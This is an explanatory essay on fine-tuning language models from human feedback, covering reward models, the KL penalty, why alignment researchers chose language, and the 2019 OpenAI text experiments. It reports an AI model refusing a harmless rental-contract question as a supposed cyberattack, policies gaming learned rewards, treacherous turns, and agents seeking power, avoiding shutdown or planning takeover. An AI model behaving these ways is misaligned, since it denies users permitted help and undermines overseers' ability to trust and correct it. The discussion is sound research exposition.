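# Research agendas for fine-tuning language models from human feedback

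## What fine-tuning from human feedback is

Fine-tuning from human feedback trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when people can recognise good behaviour, such as a useful answer or a faithful summary, but cannot write a rule that defines it. In the standard version, people compare outputs, a second neural network learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Current practice descends from the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tested on video games and simulated robots. Work on text followed from 2018, and most people first encountered the result in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released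 at the end of 2022.

### Language models before any feedback

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage, and drawing tokens one at a time from those probabilities generates new text.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text, mostly from the web. A pretrained model continues the text it is given, even when the user wants an answer. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1, with pretraining only, named George W. Bush and then went on to senators, gambling law and calendar facts,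 much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3, a model trained further at the Allen Institute for AI, answered in two sentences and stopped.

That further training is called fine-tuning, and it adapts a pretrained model to a particular task or way of behaving. The simplest kind uses demonstrations. People write good answers and the model learns to predict them, token by token, just as in pretraining. Because the demonstrations contain no bad answers, the model can't learn from them what to avoid. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) points out that the model only continues human-written text in training, but must continue its own text in use. After one odd word, it is continuing text unlike its training data, and errors accumulate.

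Reinforcement learning deals with both problems. An agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions leading to high reward become more likely. Ranzato and colleagues described text generation in these terms, with the language model as the agent, picking the next word as an action, and a single reward at the end of the passage. An agent's way of choosing actions is called its policy, and in work on language models "the policy" means the model being trained to produce the outputs.

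Reinforcement learning does not supply the reward, though. A helpful answer doesn't come with a score, as a video game does, and people cannot mark every attempt. RLHF is designed to train a model with far fewer human judgements than attempts. In OpenAI's first experiments with the method on text, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), each training run used about two million attempts and at most 60,000 human judgements.

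### The training loop

The loop starts with a prompt x, such as a news article to summarise. The policy generates several outputs for it. Ziegler and colleagues used four, so that the labeller could compare more outputs for each article they read.

A labeller, a person paid to judge or write outputs, then compares the outputs and picks the best. Ziegler and colleagues tried asking for marks out of ten, which would carry more information, but two good labellers would use the scale differently, and marks drifted during training as labellers got used to what the changing policy produced. Comparisons don't require labellers to agree on what each mark means.

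The next step is to fit the reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would judge an output. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which gives a single score r(x, y) for output y to prompt x in place of token probabilities. Fitting it requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is that the chance of a labeller picking an output is proportional to exp(r). Training then minimises

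loss = −log( exp(r(x, chosen output)) / Σ exp(r(x, option)) )

averaged over all the comparisons, where the sum runs over every option the labeller saw, the chosen one included. Ziegler and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign. That must be a slip, since minimising the printed version would drive the chosen output's score below the others.

With two options this is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for estimating ratings from pairwise contests. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins. Suppose the reward model gives one summary 1.2 and another 0.4. Since exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.4) about 1.49, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first is 3.32 / 4.81, or 69%. The loss is 0.37 if the labeller does prefer the first and 1.17 if they prefer the second, in which case the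 update pulls the two scores closer together. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ziegler and colleagues fixed it by convention, rescaling rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's outputs.

At this stage, the developers can train the policy without involving people. The policy generates an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's probabilities according to the score. This goes wrong if the policy is unconstrained, because the reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons of fairly ordinary text and will give some very strange outputs high scores by accident. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for cheerfulness against an automatic sentiment classifier without constraining it, and its samples contained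 phrases like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

The standard remedy is the KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Write π for the policy and ρ for the starting model. The policy then trains on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The log ratio measures how much more likely the output is under the policy than under the starting model. Its average over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

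When β = 0.1, an output with a reward of 1.2 and a log ratio of 5 has a penalised reward of 1.2 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.7. The log ratio of 5 means the policy is about 148 times as likely to generate that output as the starting model was. A second output with a reward of 1.0 and a log ratio of 1 has a penalised reward of 1.0 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9. Training therefore favours the second output, even though the reward model scores the first one higher. At β = 0.05 both outputs would have a penalised reward of 0.95, and at any lower β training would favour the first.

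Where does this end up if training runs to completion? The best attainable policy has a simple form:

π_opt(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The average penalised reward for a prompt equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_opt. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at π_opt. There, every output has the same penalised reward, and moving probability from one output to another cannot raise the average.

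This is much milder than always giving the top-scoring answer. The formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, so an output that was impossible at the start stays impossible. If two outputs began equally likely and have rewards of 1.2 and 1.0, their final odds are about 7.4 to 1 when β is 0.1. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began, while a tiny one puts nearly all the probability on whatever the reward model scores highest, even if that score is a mistake. Real training only approximates the formula. In a test where they could estimate the optimum, Ziegler and colleagues still found a significant gap after two million attempts, though longer training mostly closed it. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, solves the same problem directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

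Finally, the developers collect more comparisons. After enough updates, the policy generates text unlike anything the labellers compared, and the reward model's scores for it become unreliable. Comparisons of the new outputs correct this. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the comparisons are gathered at the beginning of training. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same rally indefinitely.

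Repeating the loop does not guarantee better output. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen describes using OpenAI's published code for 23 rounds of training and sampling between November 2019 and January 2020, with about 7,400 ratings he supplied himself. In a blind test, he preferred the resulting music in 93 of 210 comparisons, slightly less than half. He suspected that he had too few ratings, and he noticed that the policy could easily get high scores from the reward model for bad music.

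Developers rarely use RLHF alone. In the recipe that Lambert treats as standard, they first fine-tune the model on demonstrations so that it answers questions at all, then fit a reward model and train against it. Post-training is everything that happens after pretraining. RLHF dominated it in early 2023 and is now one component, alongside demonstrations and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which scores outputs with tests such as whether the final answer is correct or the code passes.

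### Where the parts came from

Most of this predates 2017. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone described in 2009, a person scored an agent's actions as it worked, and the system learned a reward model from the scores. By 2012 other groups' systems were learning from comparisons of behaviour instead. The tasks in this earlier work were small, according to Christiano and colleagues. Riad Akrour's group worked with systems with four degrees of freedom and assumed a reward built from hand-coded features, and Aaron Wilson's group used simulated answers in place of human ones.

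Language-processing researchers were already using reinforcement learning on text, with automatic scores as the reward. The common scores were BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, which both count the words and phrases an output shares with a human-written reference. Ranzato and colleagues trained on these scores directly and beat their baselines in translation, summarisation and image captioning. They had to start from a model that could already predict text, because a model choosing at random from a 10,000-word vocabulary has practically no chance of producing a good sentence of ten words or more.

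Training a summariser to raise an automatic score can make its summaries worse. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used reinforcement learning to raise a summariser's ROUGE-1 score on news articles from 38.30 to 41.16, but human ratings of readability fell from an average of 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10. One summary that scored a high 50 on ROUGE-1 included the text "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Adding ordinary next-word training brought readability up to 7.04, so the damage came from optimising ROUGE alone. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) replaced ROUGE with a reward learned from human ratings. ROUGE scores were lower and people liked the summaries more, although this test of rewritten summaries involved just 20 articles and three raters.

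The KL penalty came to this field from work on music generation. Control theorists had worked with the idea for years when Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to a network pretrained on melodies from 30,000 songs. They rewarded the network for following rules of composition, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. They knew the rules captured only part of what makes a tune pleasant, so they kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network and penalised departures from it. The share of notes in over-repeated stretches fell from 63% to almost nothing, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A network trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the frozen copy gave its notes an average probability of 0.026, about the same as for random choices among the 38 possible actions at each step.

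Christiano and colleagues scaled learning from comparisons up to modern reinforcement learning. Their contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and were told to choose the one "in which better things happen". They could also declare a tie or say they could not tell, and they typically answered in three to five seconds. The policy, the labelling and the reward model all ran at the same time and fed one another. The reward model was an average of several networks, and when those networks disagreed about a pair of clips, the system sent that pair to a person. On some tasks, this method did worse than picking pairs at random.

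On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. Results were uneven on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat the standard algorithm because labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. Each result with real human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences deserve little weight.

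The more telling demonstration was a task for which nobody had a reward function. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time. The cost was also modest. For an Atari game, they estimated about $36 of labour for 5,000 labels, at the US minimum wage, and $25 of computing. A year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave the agent human demonstrations at the outset and comparisons during training. The standard recipe for language models later used the same order.

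A research agenda for a training method sets out a problem, a domain in which to study it, a sequence of experiments and the people to run them. Paul Christiano described his own plan in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He wanted to find out whether costly human evaluations could be used to train AI systems in practice, which most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 doubted. He wanted to work on language, which he thought was the most important domain for studying RLHF and alignment, the effort to get AI systems to do what their developers or users intend. He planned to start with plain RLHF on language models and then build a prototype of amplification, in which AI systems help people with parts of a task too hard to judge unaided. The people to do this work came together at OpenAI in 2018, when Geoffrey Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language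 models.

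## Why language models were chosen for alignment research

In 2017, most alignment experiments used simulated robots, video games or gridworlds (small grids of squares that an agent moves around). *Alignment of Language Agents*, a 2021 DeepMind paper by Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, suggested that researchers had neglected language because a system that only produces text seemed unlikely to do serious harm. It also found that earlier reviews had mostly assumed an agent that acts on a person's behalf, often physically. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others made that assumption, and one of its examples was a cleaning robot. Within a couple of years, Amodei was working with Irving and Christiano at OpenAI to move alignment research onto language.

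In mid-2017, Christiano built the team's first prototype of RLHF on text with help from Alec Radford, a colleague, but according to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, it didn't look promising enough to scale up. The prototype used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older kind of language model that reads one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size record of what came before. Transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors, can use earlier tokens directly, but they came too late for this prototype. Christiano gives no measurements, so it is unclear whether the language model or the feedback method was the weak point. He had hoped to finish a full version in the first half of 2018, and he later called that schedule about 2.5 times too optimistic. The version that the team published in 2019 used a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural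 network. The researchers had committed to working on language well before then, on the basis of arguments.

### Supervision through language

Ziegler and colleagues argued that people will probably have to use natural language to give AI systems complex goals, because they often express their values that way. A driving game has no equivalent of a request like "shorten this letter but keep it kind." Irving made a simpler version of the argument in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. He said that developers who want a system to do what people want should ask those people, and should be able to talk through the difficult cases with them, including what people ought to want.

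This is hard to dispute as a description of people, but the early experiments made little use of it. Labellers chose among four outputs, which conveys at most two bits of information, and had no way to explain their choice. Ziegler and colleagues did suggest asking labellers to describe what was wrong with a summary, mainly because people disagreed so often about which summary was best. The tasks were to write cheerful or descriptive fiction and short summaries, which also had little to do with complex values.

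Conversation matters more for the methods that the OpenAI researchers hoped to build next. Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all use AI systems to help people judge difficult work, so people and systems have to be able to discuss it. Irving told AXRP that he, Christiano and Amodei had studied such methods through thought experiments and toy mathematical models. They needed real language to find out how the methods worked in practice. Ziegler and colleagues admitted that the models of 2019 were unlikely to be fully ready for this. The evidence they could cite was a question-answering experiment by Ethan Perez and others, in which debate between systems that quoted from a source text helped answers to generalise.

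This assumes that people will align AI by judging what it does. Christiano had thought since 2015 that the simplest plausible strategies rely on such judgments. A researcher who hoped to express human values mathematically had much less need for a model that could hold a conversation.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Irving for AXRP, said the work seemed backwards because it used human preferences to improve language models, when the stated aim was to use language to learn about human preferences. Irving replied that aligning a system in any domain X also takes language, so a researcher always ends up working on "language plus X". If X is itself language, there are fewer things to build. For instance, a group working on household robots needs both a robot that can tidy a room and a way for people to discuss with it what counts as tidy, while a group working on a text assistant can concentrate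 on the discussion.

The premise that language is necessary is too strong for simple behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do backflips without processing any language. Language becomes necessary when people can't judge behaviour by watching it. This is probably the case for the very strong systems Irving had in mind, although he also applied the premise to practical models of the time.

Language is also a broad domain, even though researchers have less to build. The OpenAI team had picked summarisation because it looked self-contained, since the article seemed to contain everything a labeller needed. Irving later found that the best summaries explain jargon or convert currencies, which takes outside knowledge. The argument also doesn't establish whether lessons learned on text carry over to other domains. Irving expected them to, and by 2022 DeepMind was working on models such as Flamingo,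 which handles images as well as text.

Language also has a practical advantage, because the web is full of people's judgements of text and nobody had a comparable archive for simulated robots. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used these judgements in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, written at Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff had recently founded. They first trained reward models on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, including edits that other users had quickly reverted as vandalism, and then fine-tuned them on smaller sets of examples. With only 500 or 5,000 pairs of examples for the final task, the extra stage made large reward models significantly more accurate.

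Askell and colleagues also found that the benefit of learning from comparisons depends on the task. When outputs vary in quality by degree, as summaries do, models trained to rank outputs did much better than models trained only to imitate good examples, and their lead tended to grow with model size. The two approaches differed little when outputs simply pass or fail, as code does in a test. Much of what people want from text is a matter of degree, so text is a good domain for trying comparisons.

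### After GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Christiano (2020), in *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, argued that it resembled "prosaic" AGI closely enough for his team to work on key alignment problems without relying on speculative analogies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and prosaic AGI would be built with known methods, without any new discovery about the nature of intelligence. Christiano thought that systems like GPT-3 could pose an existential risk if scaled up, and he told applicants that the job was not a warm-up exercise.

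Askell and colleagues also argued that if researchers can address a problem directly, "one needs a good excuse for not doing so", and that the old excuse had been the lack of a general, highly capable AI to study. They liked a text assistant as a test case because users can ask it anything, which exposes many kinds of failure, and because researchers can compare different techniques in the same setting. They thought that even persistent failure would identify the hardest problems and strengthen the case for caution in building larger models.

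GPT-3 was also a product. OpenAI sold access to it through an API, a service that lets other companies' software send prompts to the model, so its misalignment affected OpenAI's income. Customers mostly wanted help, but GPT-3 predicted how a web page would continue. One reader of *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* objected that they would pay for the best possible text predictor and didn't want OpenAI's idea of helpfulness added to it. Christiano replied that only a minority of customers wanted to predict web text, and that the rest would be better off with a model that imitates a person trying to help, even though "helpful" is hard to define. He gave no usage figures, but the popularity of ChatGPT two years later suggests that he was right about what most customers wanted.

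Another argument was that language models already had abilities their users couldn't easily access. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) gives the example of medical advice. GPT-3 had processed a great deal of text about symptoms and remedies, so it could potentially give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, but by default it improvised like a random internet user. Misalignment in this sense is a gap between what a model can do and what it does, and researchers can study it without waiting for a dangerous system. Christiano similarly thought the biggest open problem was whether and how human overseers could use "knowledge" that a model had picked up in training.

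The evidence for the gap was thin at first. It came from the way GPT-3 responded to certain prompts, and Cotra called it suggestive. Askell and colleagues had firmer evidence, although they didn't describe it as hidden knowledge. They tested a 4,600-word prompt, made up of 14 invented conversations with an assistant, on models of between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The test questions asked which of several responses was most helpful, honest or harmless. The prompt raised accuracy, especially in larger models. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the models must already have been able to tell the responses apart.

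Medical advice is a harder case, because GPT-3 might have learned what people say about an illness without learning which of those things are true. No method of eliciting its knowledge would then produce reliable advice, and a user who didn't know the answers couldn't tell that the advice was unreliable. Cotra proposed a type of experiment called sandwiching to address the second problem. Researchers choose a task at which the model's ability falls between that of non-experts and experts. They first train the model with feedback from the experts to set a standard, then try to match that performance using only the non-experts, who may divide up the work or get help from other models. For translation between English and French, the non-experts might be fluent in one language and have only a dictionary for the other.

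Models can also claim abilities they lack. Askell and colleagues gave the example of an assistant that imitates an honest person but wrongly implies that it can book a flight. They doubted that prompts could do much about this, since a prompt may only get the model to imitate some blend of the text it has seen.

### The case for games, robots and theory

Cotra considered using Go as a test case but rejected it. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, has certainly outgrown human supervision, since it makes moves that top players probably couldn't recognise as good. But it can reach its full strength by training on whether each game was won or lost, a signal that doesn't exist for health advice.

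Games are still relevant to human feedback. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Irving said that a Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, picks up bad habits and then loses badly to strong players. A language model trained against a fallible judge can go wrong in the same way. In games, researchers also know the true score, so they can measure exactly how far a learned reward departs from it, which is rarely possible with text. But games can't easily reproduce a task for which nobody knows how to write down a scoring rule.

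Cotra had a similar complaint about gridworlds. Researchers used them to demonstrate failures such as reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly without doing what its designers wanted, and then to fix those failures at small scale. She thought solutions were more likely to last if researchers developed them on large models, where they would have to deal with messy details and with systems that already outperformed some of their supervisors. Mainstream research on reliability and on the inner workings of neural networks used fairly large models, but it paid no special attention to cases where a model outperformed its supervisors.

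Kenton and colleagues argued that a system that can only produce text should be easier to manage safely during research than a robot, because it has less opportunity to take control of its surroundings. They also expected people to understand its explanations more easily than a robot's. And since companies can release software faster than physical products, language systems were likely to need aligning sooner. But they noted that a user could connect a language model's outputs to machinery, or a clever enough model could persuade someone to do it. Its explanations are also only useful if training gives it some incentive to make them true, and its inner workings are probably as hard to interpret as a robot's.

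The other alternative was theoretical research, which used mathematics and philosophy to look for a method that would work on an AI system of any strength. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took this approach, as did Christiano in some of his work. Cotra supported this research but thought that few people had the taste for it and that outsiders struggled to tell whether a paper made progress. Work on language models consisted largely of engineering, managing contractors and solving practical problems. She estimated that a strong software engineer could retrain for it in 6 to 12 months.

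Christiano had a more specific reason for putting experiments first. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he writes that much of the earlier alignment work dealt with problems that RLHF also solves, and would be needed only if RLHF took an impractical amount of human feedback. Researchers could find out whether it did by building the system. That is a good reason to try RLHF early, but it isn't evidence that theory was unnecessary for the problems RLHF leaves unsolved.

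### Objections

Many alignment researchers worried most about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. In a treacherous turn, such a system behaves well during training because it has worked out that it must, then causes harm later. A model that only continues text seems poorly suited to studying this. Kenton and colleagues thought it unclear whether the systems of 2021 had intentions at all. They noted that asking a model what it was trying to do would not be enough to find out, because nobody would know whether to trust the answer.

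Cotra accepted that her proposed projects weren't designed to reveal treachery. She replied that gridworlds and mainstream safety research did no better, and that only part of the theoretical work addressed the problem directly and it might not succeed. She also expected milder forms of treachery to appear before the catastrophic kind, giving people who already worked with large models a chance to study them, though in 2021 she had no example to offer. Askell and colleagues shared the concern that very capable systems would differ in kind from current ones, but they thought the best preparation was to align the current ones first.

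*Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, describing the team's latest result, on learning to summarise from human feedback, as "directly, straight-up relevant to real alignment problems". In a comment underneath, Christiano warned readers against taking this as an endorsement, because Yudkowsky still thought the team "pretty doomed". As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky thought the team was only moving the most important difficulties into the part of its plan that was still vague. The two judgements are compatible, since a result can be relevant to a real problem even if the rest of the plan is unsound. Both were reported by Christiano, though, who was recruiting at the time.

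Christiano thought the approach might still work. In 2023 he complained that Yudkowsky, who had little experience of getting things to work in practice, often dismissed plans as too complicated. Some of those plans were little more complex than RLHF with AI assistants for the labellers, and Christiano thought engineers could build them in small steps. This answers the objection about complexity, but it does not show that the vague part of the plan can be filled in.

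Another objection is that the research makes AI more capable. When Filan raised this on AXRP, Irving agreed that methods that turn a weak human signal into strong performance improve capabilities and risked bringing AGI closer. He accepted that risk because he saw no way to align strong systems without also improving people's ability to oversee them. Askell and colleagues also acknowledged that their comparisons of training methods could help someone with no interest in safety.

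Cotra tried to estimate the effect. Total spending on AI was roughly a hundred times spending on the kind of research she proposed, so each dollar of that research would have to attract about $100 of other investment to speed up AI in the same proportion. She thought this unlikely, but the calculation works better for typical projects than for exceptional ones. She also said that exciting demonstrations are much more likely to attract money than written arguments are. After ChatGPT was released, researchers argued over whether RLHF had attracted investment in this way.

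She also explained how her proposal differed from ordinary product development. A company seeking profit, she wrote, would pick easy tasks, write special rules for them and use a bigger model whenever that was cheaper. Her researchers would keep the model's size fixed, choose difficult tasks and look for techniques that work across domains. Sandwiching is a clear example of the difference, because no business would exclude its best experts just to test how well less expert people could do without them.

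RLHF could also undermine one reason for studying language models, that their misalignment is easy to see. If training removes everything that looks bad, only the failures that look fine will remain. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano replies that without RLHF, developers would hide the same problems with cruder fixes. He also says researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train one with a deliberately weak overseer and have a stronger one check the outputs. Researchers can therefore keep the failures visible if they want to, but a company under pressure to release a product has less reason to look for them.

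### Language models as agents

By 2026, the distinction Kenton and colleagues drew between systems that write and systems that act had largely disappeared. Agents built on language models now write and run software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. This makes the argument that language models are safer to study because they only produce text much weaker. Christiano's bet that GPT-3 resembled later, more powerful systems has so far held up well, as has Irving's view that work on language would be useful beyond conversation.

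The objection that text predictors have no goals has also weakened. Irving, who now runs research at Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence, explained why to 80,000 Hours. To finish a long task, an agent has to set useful intermediate goals and recover from its mistakes. Gathering resources and avoiding shutdown are useful intermediate goals for almost any purpose, so training an agent to plan well also trains many of the abilities it would need to seek power. Irving said it was unclear whether an agent would choose to use those abilities to seek power.

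Irving's interviewer, Tom Reed, raised an argument from Rohin Shah, a former colleague of Irving's at DeepMind. Shah argued that models won't learn to attempt to take over the world, because developers will mostly train them on tasks that take a week or at most a month, which is too short for a takeover to be worthwhile. Irving thought this was completely wrong, because a plan that takes years can consist of steps that each take less than a week, and a model that has learned to correct its errors might carry them out in sequence. He allowed that poor long-term planning might still prevent a model from doing this.

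Irving is much less confident that evidence from today's language models will apply to stronger ones. In 2018 or 2019, he and Amodei sketched their disagreement on blackboards at OpenAI. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving expected a sharp change somewhere beyond human ability, where nobody has data.

Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example from Sparrow, a DeepMind model of about 2022. It had learned to answer factual questions without being racist, but when the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily produced horrible racist poems. Reed suggested that a more capable model would not make that mistake. Irving answered that Claude Fable, a recent Anthropic model, had just refused to help with a question about his rental contract, apparently because it treated the question as a possible cyberattack.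 These are anecdotes about two models, and Irving accepts that generalisation may improve with capability. They show that good behaviour on one kind of request can fail to carry over to another, even when a person would see the two as closely related.

Supervising AI through discussion also hasn't been fully tested. Human debaters can go back and forth for hours, but Irving said that when current models reason against each other, their accuracy decays and the exchange breaks down after a couple of turns. A superintelligent model would presumably manage far more turns, so experiments on current models can't show how well the method would work with one. Irving therefore wants theory alongside the experiments, and Resolution's initial research areas include learning theory and complexity theory. He believes that the large AI companies do hardly any theoretical work, and that AI may speed it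 up because a computer can check a proof. He has an interest in saying so because he founded an organisation to do this research, but he also spent years arguing for experiments on language models.

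## The first experiments on text and the lessons drawn from them

OpenAI published its first results on text in September 2019. Ziegler and colleagues had trained versions of the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage of fiction in a particular style, and the other two were to summarise news articles or Reddit posts. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for each style. Summarisation took 60,000, and the resulting models mostly copied sentences from the text, which the labellers liked. Many of the same researchers tried summarisation again in 2020, after changing how they worked with labellers, and got much better summaries.

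### Cheerful and descriptive fiction

The researchers first used a classifier in place of human labellers. They trained it on Amazon reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and the continuation with the more positive score always counted as the preferred one. They could also train a policy directly on the classifier's score, which gave them a result to compare the method against. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these simulated choices, training through a reward model worked nearly as well as training directly on the score.

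For the real tasks, labellers read an excerpt from a collection of books and chose among four continuations, each about a sentence long. In one task they chose the most "positive and happy" continuation, and in the other the one with the most vivid physical description. For the "positive and happy" task, they were also instructed to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, whatever its mood.

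Labellers preferred the model fine-tuned on 5,000 comparisons to the starting model 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. The paper's introduction gives 86% for cheerfulness, but its results table and OpenAI's announcement post, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), give 88%. One excerpt ends with three people walking up to the counter of a police station. They ask to speak to an officer in one of the starting model's continuations, while in one from the fine-tuned model the constable stands up and smiles, "obviously pleased to see them".

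Labellers also preferred this model 77% of the time to one trained on the review classifier, perhaps because praise for a product is a poor guide to cheerfulness in a story. Models trained on 20,000 comparisons did about as well as those trained on 5,000. Ziegler and colleagues pointed to earlier work in which a pretrained model learned to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. If GPT-2 could already distinguish cheerful text from gloomy text, the comparisons only had to show which kind people wanted.

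### Why the team chose summaries

Summarisation is harder to judge, because a summary can read well and still miss the main point or get a fact wrong. Irving told AXRP that the team chose it anyway because it looked self-contained.

Summaries also needed human judges, because automatic scores were a poor guide to quality. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* compared ROUGE, the usual automatic score, with people's ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles. About six in ten of the summaries with good ROUGE scores were not good according to the raters. The researchers also had human-written summaries for comparison. The CNN/Daily Mail dataset pairs news articles with short summaries, and the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset pairs Reddit posts with the summaries that posters added.

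Irving later decided that the best summaries draw on outside knowledge, but under the 2019 instructions a summary was bad if it included information that didn't appear in the text. A labeller who followed this rule strictly would have treated a helpful outside explanation as if it were made up. Irving worked on GopherCite, a DeepMind model that supports its answers with quotations, partly because he wanted a more natural setting in which people could ask about anything and look up what they needed.

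### Models that learned to copy

For each summary, GPT-2 received up to 500 tokens of an article or post followed by "TL;DR:", and generated up to 75 tokens. The models trained only on comparisons never saw the human-written summaries. Labellers from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, then compared summaries of 1,024 texts from each dataset, and the majority of three labellers decided each comparison. The table shows how often they preferred summaries from the model trained on 60,000 comparisons to each alternative.

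| Alternative | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on those summaries, then on 60,000 comparisons | 80% | 74% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model's summaries beat human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts, which is suspicious for a model of this size, and Ziegler and colleagues found it worrying. The same model lost to the crude method of copying the first three sentences, which itself beat the human-written summaries on 97% of posts and 89% of articles.

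The model had also learned to copy. It took 71% of its summary sentences whole from the post on TL;DR, and 98% whole from the article on CNN/Daily Mail. By OpenAI's count, the figures for human-written summaries were about 1% and 3%. The model opened with the first three words of the text in 28% of its TL;DR summaries and 78% of its CNN/Daily Mail summaries, but almost never did so when the text began with a greeting such as "hello" or a label such as "Winner:". GPT-2 rarely copied such openings before any feedback either, so the model may not have learned to avoid them from the labellers.

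The model fine-tuned only on human feedback mostly copied sentences from the source, so its summaries were usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model from each dataset and judged 26 of this model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate. (The paper's text gives 90% and 95%, which only roughly match these counts.) GPT-2 without fine-tuning produced 6 accurate summaries on each dataset. A model fine-tuned on human-written summaries produced only 8 on Reddit and 19 on news, because it paraphrased badly, swapping names or running separate sentences together. Fine-tuning that model further on human feedback gave summaries with far less copying than the feedback-only model's, but only 11 and 20 were accurate. None of the models could paraphrase and stay reliably accurate.

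Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. The first was that their instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. GPT-2 copied occasionally at the start, and because those summaries tended to be accurate, labellers chose them and training made copying more common. This accounts for the policy's behaviour, but it doesn't explain why labellers rejected human-written summaries that were also accurate. The researchers read the human-written summaries and thought they conveyed the overall message better than the copied ones. Their second explanation was that labellers wanted to work quickly, and recognising a sentence copied from the article takes much less time than checking a paraphrase.

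*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* appeared in the same month and suggests that a preference for copied sentences was not entirely due to laziness. The team, mostly at the Technical University of Darmstadt, used their learned reward to train a system that selects whole sentences. Five people rated its summaries of 30 news articles at 2.52 out of 3 on average, against 2.27 for the better of two earlier systems. A second system, which rephrased the sentences it selected, got lower ratings in a separate test. In one error, it attributed the boxer Manny Pacquiao's promise to be on time to his opponent, Floyd Mayweather. With the models of 2019, copying was often the better choice, at least for news. The Darmstadt team also gave its sentence-selecting system a small bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences.

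### How far people agreed

Four-way comparisons of summaries are hard even for people trying to apply the same standard. Ziegler and colleagues took 100 comparisons from each of two tasks, had two of the researchers answer each one, and measured how often two people picked the same option. Random choices would match 25% of the time.

| Who is being compared | Cheerfulness | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
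| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

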